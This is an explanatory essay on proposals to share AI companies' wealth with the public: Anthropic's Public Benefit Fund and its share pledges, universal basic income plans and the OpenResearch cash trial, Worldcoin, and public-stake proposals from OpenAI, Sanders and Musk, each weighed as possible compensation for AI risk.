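Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and did not copy its profit cap, but before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, they promised to give away shares. The company committed 5% of its stock to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and the seven co-founders pledged 80% of their own holdings. The company also agreed to add its own shares to those employees donate. Anthropic counts these commitments together as roughly 20% of its stock, though some would be much easier to withdraw than others.

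### A fund that the company owns

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If stockholders approved, the fund would receive 5% of the shares. The board could then choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the tax-code category for most American charities, because an LLC can switch between kinds of giving, such as a large gift to a nonprofit or cash payments to a particular group of people. An LLC can also pay for lobbying and election campaigns, but Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for either.

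This flexibility makes the pledge less secure. A donor cannot take back money given to a charity, and an attorney general can sue if the charity's managers misuse it. But shares in a wholly owned LLC remain under the owner's control, so unless the LLC's governing agreement forbids it, Anthropic could replace the managers, change the fund's purposes, or close it and recover the shares. Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that the company would publish details of the fund's governance in the following months.

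American accounting rules exclude stock held by a company's own subsidiary from the company's share count. Other shareholders therefore lose almost nothing, and the public doesn't benefit, until the fund sells its shares or gives them away. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity that already owns its stake.

Accounts differ on whether the fund has its shares yet. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report from after the listing, reports that the fund already holds nearly 850 million shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from the same period, describes the 5% as a plan. Neither mentions a stockholder vote. The founders would have little trouble winning one, since they hold just over half of the votes on general matters.

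### The founders' 80%

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding from the amended prospectus. The holdings range from 241 million to 245 million shares and total about 1.7 billion. At the offering price of $83, each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, and each would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%. The Associated Press valued the whole pledge at $112 billion.

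According to *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a report in the Turkish daily *Takvim*, the listing documents make clear that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders can withdraw them. Lawyers write such documents to protect the company, so the wording is poor evidence of what the founders intend, though it makes a lawsuit to enforce the pledges very hard to win. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity that relied on it, but no charity could reasonably rely on a promise that the founders had openly kept the right to withdraw. The founders also have not publicly named the charities that would receive the money.

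Membership in Giving What We Can is better evidence of what they intend. Its members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective causes. Amodei became the 43rd member in 2010, when he was a student and long before he had a fortune to protect. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees belong, including two other co-founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark.

A sincere-looking promise can also fail. Sam Bankman-Fried was the 1,888th member of Giving What We Can, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and he went to prison for fraud. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

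Donors can remove doubt about whether they will keep a pledge by giving up ownership early. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year, according to a spokesperson quoted in The New York Times. If Anthropic's seven founders did the same, their pledge would no longer depend on their continued willingness to give.

### Matching what employees give

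About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a programme in which they pledge shares to causes of their choice and the company contributes additional shares. UA.News reports that Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer staff. The company contributes Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote.

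This looks like the firmest of the pledges. Anthropic disclosed in its registration document that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations on pledges made before 30 September. The company also made its promise to identifiable people, its employees, so they would have a much better chance in court than the public. But it owes its shares only when an employee donates, and employees may change their minds.

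The money may also arrive slowly. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Donors cannot take back shares they put into such an account, but US law sets no deadline for passing the money on to working charities.

### What the shares are worth

The table values each pledge at the $83 offering price and divides it among eight billion people. It assumes that TechCrunch's estimate of employees' pledges, about $23 billion at a share price near $95, excludes the founders' pledges.

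| Pledge | Value at $83 a share | Per person worldwide | Who could hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $8.80 | The company |
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | $14.00 | Each founder |
| Employees' donations | $20 billion | $2.50 | Each employee |
| Company's matching shares | $46 billion | $5.70 | Nobody, once the employee gives |
| Total | $248 billion | $31.00 | |

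At $95 a share, the fund alone would be worth about $80 billion, or $10 a person.

At the American value of a statistical life, $31 compensates for a risk of death of about one in 320,000. For the woman who lives on $800 a year, the logarithmic formula implies that $31 compensates for a risk of about one in 2,200. The equal payment of $17,000 for a 1% risk is about 550 times as large as $31.

The fund could grow considerably if Anthropic's value rises. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline for these increases when it announced the fund, but UA.News reports that it is the offering price, so the first increase becomes possible at $124.50 a share. At that price, Anthropic would be worth over $2 trillion and the extra 2% about $42 billion.

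The published terms are ambiguous about the steps after that. If "every 50% increase" means another half of the original price, the next steps come at $166 and $207.50. If it means 50% above the previous step, they come at $186.75 and about $280. The table shows how much difference the reading makes, assuming that the board approves every step and the number of shares stays the same.

| Share price | Fund's share, equal steps | Per person | Fund's share, compounding steps | Per person |
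|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 5% | $9 | 5% | $9 |
| $124.50 | 7% | $19 | 7% | $19 |
| $166 | 9% | $32 | 7% | $25 |
| $415 | 21% | $185 | 11% | $97 |
| $830 | 41% | $723 | 15% | $265 |

If the share price reached ten times the offering price, equal steps would give the fund a larger stake in the company than the OpenAI Foundation now holds in OpenAI. As under the Windfall Clause, the fund receives a rising share of an extreme success. But $723 is only about 4% of the equal payment for a 1% risk.

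Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund could sell shares and pay people before anyone knows how AGI turns out, and the listing makes its shares easier to sell. Selling the whole stake at once would depress the price and raise less than $70 billion, but the fund could sell gradually.

### Who can enforce the company's purpose

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", as Anthropic put it in the prospectus, against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter.

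In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 offer to buy Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other considerations in such a sale.

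This freedom makes a large gift easier to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues had to ask whether a conventional company's donation was small enough to count as reasonable. A shareholder who challenged Anthropic's fund would have to overcome the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit, as well as the stockholders' approval if they give it. A draft prospectus seen by Reuters also warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

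But the public has no right to demand that balance. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they would gain from its public purpose. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For Anthropic, 2% would cost about $28 billion, so the $2 million limit applies. That is about 24,000 shares at the offering price, which a foundation or a rich campaigner could afford but the girl in the Azerbaijani village could not.

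Without limits on who can sue, almost anyone could sue a public benefit corporation, as with a charity. Charity law relies on attorneys general to bring these suits, while Delaware relies on the corporation's stockholders, whose own money is at stake when the company puts the public first.

A stockholder who sued would probably lose. A court accepts a decision by directors who were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. If the share price reached $124.50 and the board declined to add the 2% because it wanted to spend more on safety research, that decision would easily pass this test.

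Directors must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how the company has served its purpose, and Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. There is little precedent, since the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

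### The trust that elects the board

The fund's growth depends on the board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect most of the directors. The Trust has up to five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and public policy. Its power comes from a single Class T share with no claim on profits, so the trustees have less reason than other shareholders to object to a gift that lowers the stock price.

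The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it first appears. The trust elects three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control that vote through Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to the appointment. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote.

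The trust can also be dissolved, but only if all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree, NPR reported. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety. A single dissenting founder could still block the dissolution. Even if someone without the trust's mission acquired the Class T share, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

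The trust therefore gives the fund useful but indirect protection. Trustees could replace directors who emptied the fund for the company's benefit, but they do not manage the company day to day and have no power over the founders' personal fortunes.

Anthropic's finances could eventually test the arrangement. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly what the fund's shares were worth at the offering price. For now the company has little reason to use those shares, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. If money became scarce, the board would be tempted to use the fund's $70 billion of stock because the company owns the LLC that holds it, a temptation it would not face if an independent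 charity held the stock.

### Reactions to the fund

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubted that the public would gain. "You've put 20% of your equity in an LLC," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. "Whether it serves the public good remains to be seen." He had the percentage wrong, because the LLC gets 5% and the 20% includes the founders' and employees' pledges. But his doubt is reasonable as long as the company controls the fund and has not explained how it will choose recipients.

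The investor Vijar Kohli argued that setting up the fund just before the listing would distort the company's ownership, give votes to whoever ran the fund and make it harder to raise money. But the listing then raised a record $81.3 billion. The worry about votes also seems overstated, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. And announcing the fund early was fairer to new investors, who knew about the possible 2% steps when they decided what to pay.

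Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" and said he would do so himself. This would meet two objections, since people would own the shares and no manager could redirect them. But if the shares were divided equally among everyone, each person would get about a tenth of one share, worth $8.80. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, supplies phones to people who lack them for about $15, more than that portion would be worth. If the fund instead gave everything to the poorest 800 million people, each would get about $88. That would be a real help to someone living on $800 a year, but everyone else exposed to the risk would receive nothing.

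### Is the money payment for risk?

Anthropic explains the fund in terms of its mission and the harm AI could do to workers. Its safety research, biomedical work and nonprofit discounts have commercial value, so they stay inside the company, and the fund is for work that doesn't fit there. The company's main example is the labour market, where AI could create great wealth and also "cause instability for many workers". It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing this problem, and said bolder approaches might be needed. Press reports of the launch give the same reasons, and none presents the fund as compensation for the risk of catastrophe.

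The fund is better suited to compensating people for lost jobs than for catastrophe. If AI replaces many workers, Anthropic's shares will probably rise, and the fund will have the most to give when the most people need help, but the shares will be worthless if AI kills everyone. A fund for displaced workers would also leave out many people whom AGI endangers, such as farmers whose work AI hardly affects.

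Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a new trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, described the trust's purpose in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company's structure tries to ensure that the long-run benefits of AI for humanity "far outweigh the risks". This test weighs total benefits against total risks, like the standard risk-benefit analysis that Hansson criticised. A trustee could apply it faithfully and still approve a plan that left some people much worse off.

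The founders' and employees' donations may come closer to addressing the risk, although the donors do not call them compensation either. UA.News expects much of the employees' money to go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. Successful safety research would protect everyone, including people no payment could reach. But the causes vary by giver. In November Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco from outside the fund, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

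## Basic income paid from AI's gains

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic choose which causes their money supports. A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, would instead let recipients decide how to spend the money. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both backed versions of the idea for years, and OpenAI helped pay for a large trial. But their proposals rely on governments to make the payments, and neither man has bound his own company to contribute.

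### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman suggested in a short 2017 post, *American Equity*, that every adult US citizen should get a yearly share of the country's GDP. He developed this into a plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected AI to do more and more of people's work, making goods cheaper and shifting power from workers to owners. Taxes on wages would then raise too little, so he proposed taxing companies and land.

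Companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

Altman chose shares because, like O'Keefe and colleagues, he worried that companies could manipulate their profits. A company could pay by issuing new shares each year, and after ten years its original owners would hold about 78% of it. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it has sought, OpenAI would owe about $31 billion a year, which is roughly thirty times what its Foundation plans to spend and equals $125 for each American adult. But because OpenAI is still private, Altman's rules would let it delay paying for a limited number of years.

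He started with American companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in value in ten years and that the tax itself would reduce their value by 15%. The table repeats the calculation with current figures. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 3,960 when the essay appeared and at about 7,780 around the time *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) reported on Musk's rival plan. If all American companies rose in step with the index, they are now worth about $98 trillion. The value of land is harder to establish, so the table uses two figures.

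| | Altman's forecast for 2031 | Late 2026, land at its 2021 value | Late 2026, land doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $100 trillion | $98 trillion | $98 trillion |
| Land | $60 trillion | $30 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Total after a 15% fall | $136 trillion | $109 trillion | $134 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $3.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $13,600 | $10,900 | $13,400 |

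Altman gave the first result as about $13,500. Company values have grown about as much in five and a half years as he expected in ten, so that forecast was cautious. He also expected technology to make $13,500 buy much more than it did in 2021, but so far consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then.

The 15% fall in prices also looks too small. Suppose shares and land earn their owners 4% a year in dividends, buybacks and rent, and investors insist on the same return after the tax as before it. Prices would then drop to 4 / (4 + 2.5), or 62% of their old level, and the 2031 payment would be about $9,800. Investors might accept a lower return if nearly every American asset carried the same tax, so the actual fall could be somewhere between 15% and 38%.

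A $13,500 payment would be a raise of about a third for an American who owns no shares or land and spends $40,000 a year. By the formula for payments that only survivors collect, it would offset a 4% to 5% risk of death, far more than any company's pledge would offset. But Congress could adopt the same tax without AGI, and at 2021 values it would have paid each adult $6,800. Only the extra money that AGI brings in can therefore count as compensation for its dangers. An American with average holdings would pay as much in tax as she received.

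Foreigners who own American shares would pay the tax and get nothing back, and the girl in the Azerbaijani village would get nothing either. The plan also gives no one a way to refuse the AI revolution, which Altman described as "unstoppable". It does better on timing, because small payments would begin soon after the law passed, although the full rate would wait until GDP had grown by 50%. But Altman would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments, so someone who feared a catastrophe could not take the money early.

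### From cash to computing power

Altman has since moved away from cash. In 2025 he floated "universal extreme wealth", in which people would receive part of what AI produces. Straight Arrow News' *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* describes an example in which AI generates 20 quintillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process and produce) a year. Companies would sell 60% of them as usual, and everyone in the world would share the rest equally.

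That comes to a billion tokens a year for each of eight billion people. Each person's share would be worth $1,000 a year at $1 per million tokens, or $100 at ten cents. Kim's Korean newspaper report, *3년간 매달 공짜돈”…‘900억’ 쏟은 기본소득실험, 의외의 결과 벌어졌다*, says people could use, sell or trade their share of computing power. Unlike the 2021 plan, this one would include the Azerbaijani village. But a villager without a computer would have to sell her share, and the price would be low if billions of people were selling at once.

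In March 2026 Altman said that AI was upsetting the balance of power between labour and capital. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he added, according to Fortune (2026). In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI companies through state-held shares. In May Altman told The Atlantic that he believed in basic income less strongly than he once had. According to Kim, Altman's reason was that a fixed cash payment does not give people a shared interest in the gains as power shifts towards capital.

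A serious argument for giving people ownership instead of cash is that people who live on a payment depend on whoever makes it, and can't strike as needed workers can. Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control over capital they give individuals, with philanthropic giving at the bottom. It considers a world in which the owners of robots keep making transfers because each expects the others to do so, and warns that a shock or a renegotiation among them could end the arrangement. Shares are harder to take away than a monthly payment, though a government could still change the law that protects them.

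Musk still supports cash payments and now proposes larger ones. He backed basic income in 2016 and supported the presidential candidate Andrew Yang's plan for $1,000 a month in 2019, according to Enikos' *Έλον Μασκ*. On 17 April 2026 he posted that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the cheques would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increased the supply of money. He repeated the idea in June, according to Mullick (2026), *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*. At the White House at the end of September, he said that AI would most likely bring universal high income and better healthcare for all (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*).

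Musk's argument about inflation is sound in principle but requires a lot of growth. The United States produces about $85,000 a person, or roughly $29 trillion a year. If output grew by 10% in a year, the Treasury could hand out about $2.9 trillion of new money, or $11,600 an adult, without much effect on prices. That assumes nobody else spends more, including the workers and shareholders whose incomes would also be rising. At the usual 2% growth, the limit would be about $2,300 an adult. Straight Arrow News notes that the Federal Reserve attributed 2.5 percentage points of inflation to pandemic stimulus cheques. Musk's version would also require no new tax on AI companies, because the money would come from the Treasury.

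### What $1,000 a month did

The trial that Altman helped fund is the best evidence on how Americans use unconditional cash. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he founded, organised it. Accounts of his contribution differ. Kim says he put in $14 million of the $60 million raised, using his own money, while University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* says OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid to participants.

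*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Household income averaged about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the larger payment added 40%. Of the participants, 96% answered the final main survey. The table gives the effect of the larger payment, from the paper's January 2026 revision.

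| Outcome | Change | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Own yearly income, without the payments | −$1,800 | 5.4% lower |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | −$3,200 | 6.7% lower |
| Share of people in work | −4.1 percentage points | |
| Own working hours | −1.3 a week | about eight days a year |
| Average spell out of work | +0.8 months | 7.8 months in the control group |
| Hourly wage | −13 cents | too small to tell from zero |
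| Recorded spending | about +$285 a month | 30% of the extra $950 |

The household income figure is an estimate, adjusted because participants probably left out some income in their own answers, which gave a larger fall of $4,300. Partners cut their hours by about as much as participants did. People spent most of the extra free time on leisure, and the trial found no clear increase in childcare or study. The payments made them more interested in starting a business but did not measurably increase the number who did. Participants did not find better jobs either, even though they could afford to search for longer.

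For each extra dollar they received, households earned about 28 cents less and reported spending about 30 cents more. They saved very little, so most of the remaining 42 cents was probably spending that the surveys missed. Vivalt and colleagues note that the government's survey captures only about 73% of comparable spending.

The effects on health were disappointing. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security that faded quickly. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, and OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) estimated that their medical spending rose by about $20 a month. Physical health did not improve, and neither did mental health after the first year. Life satisfaction rose in the first year and returned to the control group's level in the second.

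After the payments stopped, employment records showed a smaller gap between the groups, which was no longer statistically significant. A supplementary plan by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, sets out methods for analysing outcomes up to March 2026 but gives no results. AEA RCT Registry (2026), the public register of economics trials, added the plan in July. Bartik and colleagues disclose that they had already analysed some of the later data when they posted the plan.

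*On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the trial, called it the best data available on basic income but warned that the trial differed from a real one in many ways. The payments went to 1,000 people in 19 counties, too few to affect wages, rents or taxes. They ended after three years, and people who know that will be slower to leave a job than people with an income for life. The closest permanent payment in America, Alaska's oil dividend, was only $1,606 in 2019.

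The trial also added money to the incomes of people who could still find work, whereas a basic income after AGI might have to replace wages entirely. The control group's average income was about $33,000, so $12,000 a year would cover a little over a third of it. The trial didn't test whether people could live on that, or whether a town where most people had lost their jobs would still have shops and a tax base.

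The participants also took on no danger in return for the money. But the results raise doubts about the formulas economists use to price risk, which assume that more consumption keeps making life better. If the gain in wellbeing from a 40% rise in income disappears within two years, a large payment may compensate for less danger than the formulas imply. However, the participants clearly valued the time and goods they bought, and Vivalt and colleagues cite research on lottery winners that found lasting gains in wellbeing.

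### World's payment across borders

World, which launched as Worldcoin in July 2023, is the closest thing so far to a payment that people in most countries can claim. Altman co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. A new user looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which scans her irises to check that she has not signed up before. She can then claim free units of a cryptocurrency, WLD, where local rules allow it. Its founders presented the system as a possible route to a basic income funded by AI. A Windfall Trust for all eight billion people alive would need a similar check to avoid paying anyone twice.

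At launch, a new user could claim 25 units worth about $50, which is more than three weeks' income for the woman who lives on $800 a year. World said in spring 2025 that it had verified more than 12 million people, or about one in 670 of the world's population. The currency they received traded above $11 in March 2024 and at around $1 a year later.

The payment could not stay near $50 if everyone claimed it. World set aside 75% of its initial 10 billion units for users, less than one for each person alive. No AI company's profits back the currency, and owning it gives no claim on OpenAI. Its price depends on what other buyers will pay.

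Regulators have objected mainly to the iris scans. Kenya suspended sign-ups in August 2023, after crowds queued for the money. Spain and Portugal ordered World to stop collecting biometric data in March 2024, and Hong Kong did the same in May. Indonesia suspended the service in May 2025, and authorities in the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand acted against it later that year. American residents could not claim the currency until May 2025.

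In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying for iris scans, reasoning that money could interfere with a person's free consent, especially if they were in need. This reasoning is also a problem for the idea that AI's gains could buy the world's agreement to AI's risks. If $50 is enough to make a poor person's consent to an eye scan doubtful, a larger sum for accepting a chance of extinction would make their consent even more doubtful.

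### Payment for lost jobs and payment for risk

Most of these proposals are meant to address job losses. Musk offers his cheques as an answer to unemployment. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Amodei suggests funding it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders justifies his bill for a public fund of AI shares differently, arguing that AI is built on the work of millions of people. None of them presents the money as compensation for the danger of building AGI.

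A payment for lost work and a payment for risk would go to different people. The table compares what four people might be owed, using the earlier values for a 1% risk of death.

| Person | For lost work | For a 1% risk, valued at her own country's incomes | For a 1% risk, equal payment worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| American office worker who loses a $60,000 job to AI | $60,000 a year until she finds similar work | $100,000 | $17,000 |
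| Retired American teacher | Nothing | $100,000 | $17,000 |
| Farmer living on $800 a year, whose work AI does not affect | Nothing | $670 | $17,000 |
| AI engineer who keeps her job | Nothing | $100,000, less what she gains from her shares | $17,000, less the same gains |

Suppose AI put a tenth of American workers out of a job, about 16 million people earning $60,000 each. Replacing their wages would cost $960 billion a year. Divided equally among 250 million adults, the same money would give each of them $3,840 a year, which would not cover a laid-off worker's housing. To replace her full wage with a universal payment, the government would have to pay every adult $60,000, at a cost of $15 trillion a year, or about half of what the country produces. A universal payment is a costly way to replace wages because most of it goes to people who have not lost any. Supporters answer that it also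 reaches people whom a targeted scheme would miss, such as a shopkeeper whose customers have been laid off.

The office worker is owed payment for both her lost income and the risk, and a single cheque can easily seem to cover both. If she loses $60,000 a year and receives Altman's $13,500, she is $46,500 worse off before anyone has paid her for the risk. Altman would reply that cheaper goods will close the gap, but prices would have to fall by more than three-quarters for $13,500 to buy what $60,000 buys now. Until then, she has no reason under the survivors' formula to accept any risk.

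The debts for lost wages and for risk also grow for different reasons. A developer that built a perfectly safe AGI and put everyone out of work would owe a great deal for lost wages and nothing for risk. If its system replaced nobody but had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would owe everyone alive for the risk but nothing for lost wages.

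## Public stakes in AI companies

A basic income lasts only as long as a government keeps paying it. If the public owned part of the AI industry instead, it would hold an asset that could pay out every year, and perhaps a vote on what the companies did. Four American proposals from 2026 would give the public such a stake. Three would use a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a state. Norway and Alaska built theirs from oil revenue, while these funds would hold shares in AI companies. The fourth proposal would give shares directly to children.

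### OpenAI's wealth fund and Altman's 5%

In April OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a Public Wealth Fund for "every citizen", including people who own no investments. The fund would hold a mix of long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, pointed out that the paper left open where the money would come from. OpenAI suggested only that policymakers and AI companies work this out together. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000, but nobody had put any money into a fund.

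In July the Financial Times reported that Altman's company, OpenAI, had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, OpenAI executives suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could contribute similar stakes, but there was no indication that any of them had agreed, and the Trump administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

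At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $125 to each of 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each American would get about $6 annually. Arab48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reported that investors put $11 billion into OpenAI in November at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, which would raise the one-time payment to $184 or the annual payment to $9.

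The US government has some experience as a shareholder. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term in which the government took shares or rights to buy them. The largest chip investment was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel. But the government obtained these stakes in exchange for money, loans or supply agreements, often under legal authority that analysts consider untested. None pays a dividend to citizens. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for giving the public a share of an AI company. Trump liked the idea and told reporters that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". But the talks were still conceptual in July, and the US government was not among the reported investors in OpenAI's November round.

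### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a public stake ten times as large, and he would make it mandatory. On 18 June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax payable only in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, giving the government half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

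The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it takes at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company such as Google, which also has other businesses, would have to separate its AI business first. According to a summary also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters abroad while their managers stayed in the United States.

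*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. Over 40 years, each person would receive about $41,000, which compensates for a risk of death of about one in 240 at the American value of a statistical life. No AI company has pledged anything close to that.

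The $7 trillion estimate is more doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic are valued at $1.25 trillion and $1.1 trillion, so half of each would come to less than $1.2 trillion in total. The rest would have to come mostly from chipmakers, owners of data centres and the AI businesses of large technology companies, and nobody knows what those AI businesses would be worth as separate companies. The estimate also assumes that share prices would not fall when investors learned that the government would own half of each company and use its votes for purposes other than profit. If prices fell by a third, the yearly payment would be about $690.

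Finding cash for the payments is a bigger problem. The bill would bar payments that required the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders expected the money to come from company dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay $350 billion to the owners of the other half. Anthropic's share of these payments would be about $55 billion a year, or 5% of its $1.1 trillion value. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, and an operating loss of $567 million. So for some years the fund could be worth trillions and have very little to distribute.

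The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call noted. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### A share for each American child

Elon Musk's promise is the simplest of the four. In October, the day after Anthropic announced its public benefit fund, he wrote that he would give one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" next year. SpaceX, his rocket company, also develops the Grok AI models. The National multiplied the $146 share price by the 73 million Americans under 18 and got about $10.7 billion. That is roughly 1% of a $1 trillion fortune.

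Musk gave no details. He could use Trump Accounts, the federal savings programme for children, but the Treasury planned to enrol at most 60 million children automatically, so about 13 million would need another route. The gift, which he described as "the first of many", would go only to children. He made the promise in a social media post, which is not a contract, and children who have done nothing in return would struggle to enforce it.

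| Proposal | Who pays | Amount | Legal route | Who receives it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Every citizen | A paper for discussion |
| Altman's 5% | OpenAI, and other developers if they agree | $184 per American, once | A voluntary transfer to a public fund | The government and US citizens | Talks, with no known agreement |
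| Sanders's bill | Existing owners of large AI companies | About $1,000 a year per American, if the companies pay dividends | A federal tax in shares | Everyone in the United States | Lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it |
| Musk's share | Musk | About $146 per child, once | A gift | Americans under 18 | Due in 2027, without details |

Many Americans disliked what the AI industry was doing when the proposals came out. In an AP-NORC poll cited by The National, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll, about 73% of voters opposed data centres in their communities. Neither question was about ownership, so the polls do not show that Americans want a public stake. Someone who wants AI to slow down might welcome shares as a way to vote for that, or see them as a bribe to stop objecting.

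### Whether a dividend lasts

Alaska has paid citizens from a common fund for longer than anywhere else in America. Its voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, the state first deposited oil money in 1977, and the fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. Universal Asset Owners put the fund's value at more than $91.2 billion in May 2026.

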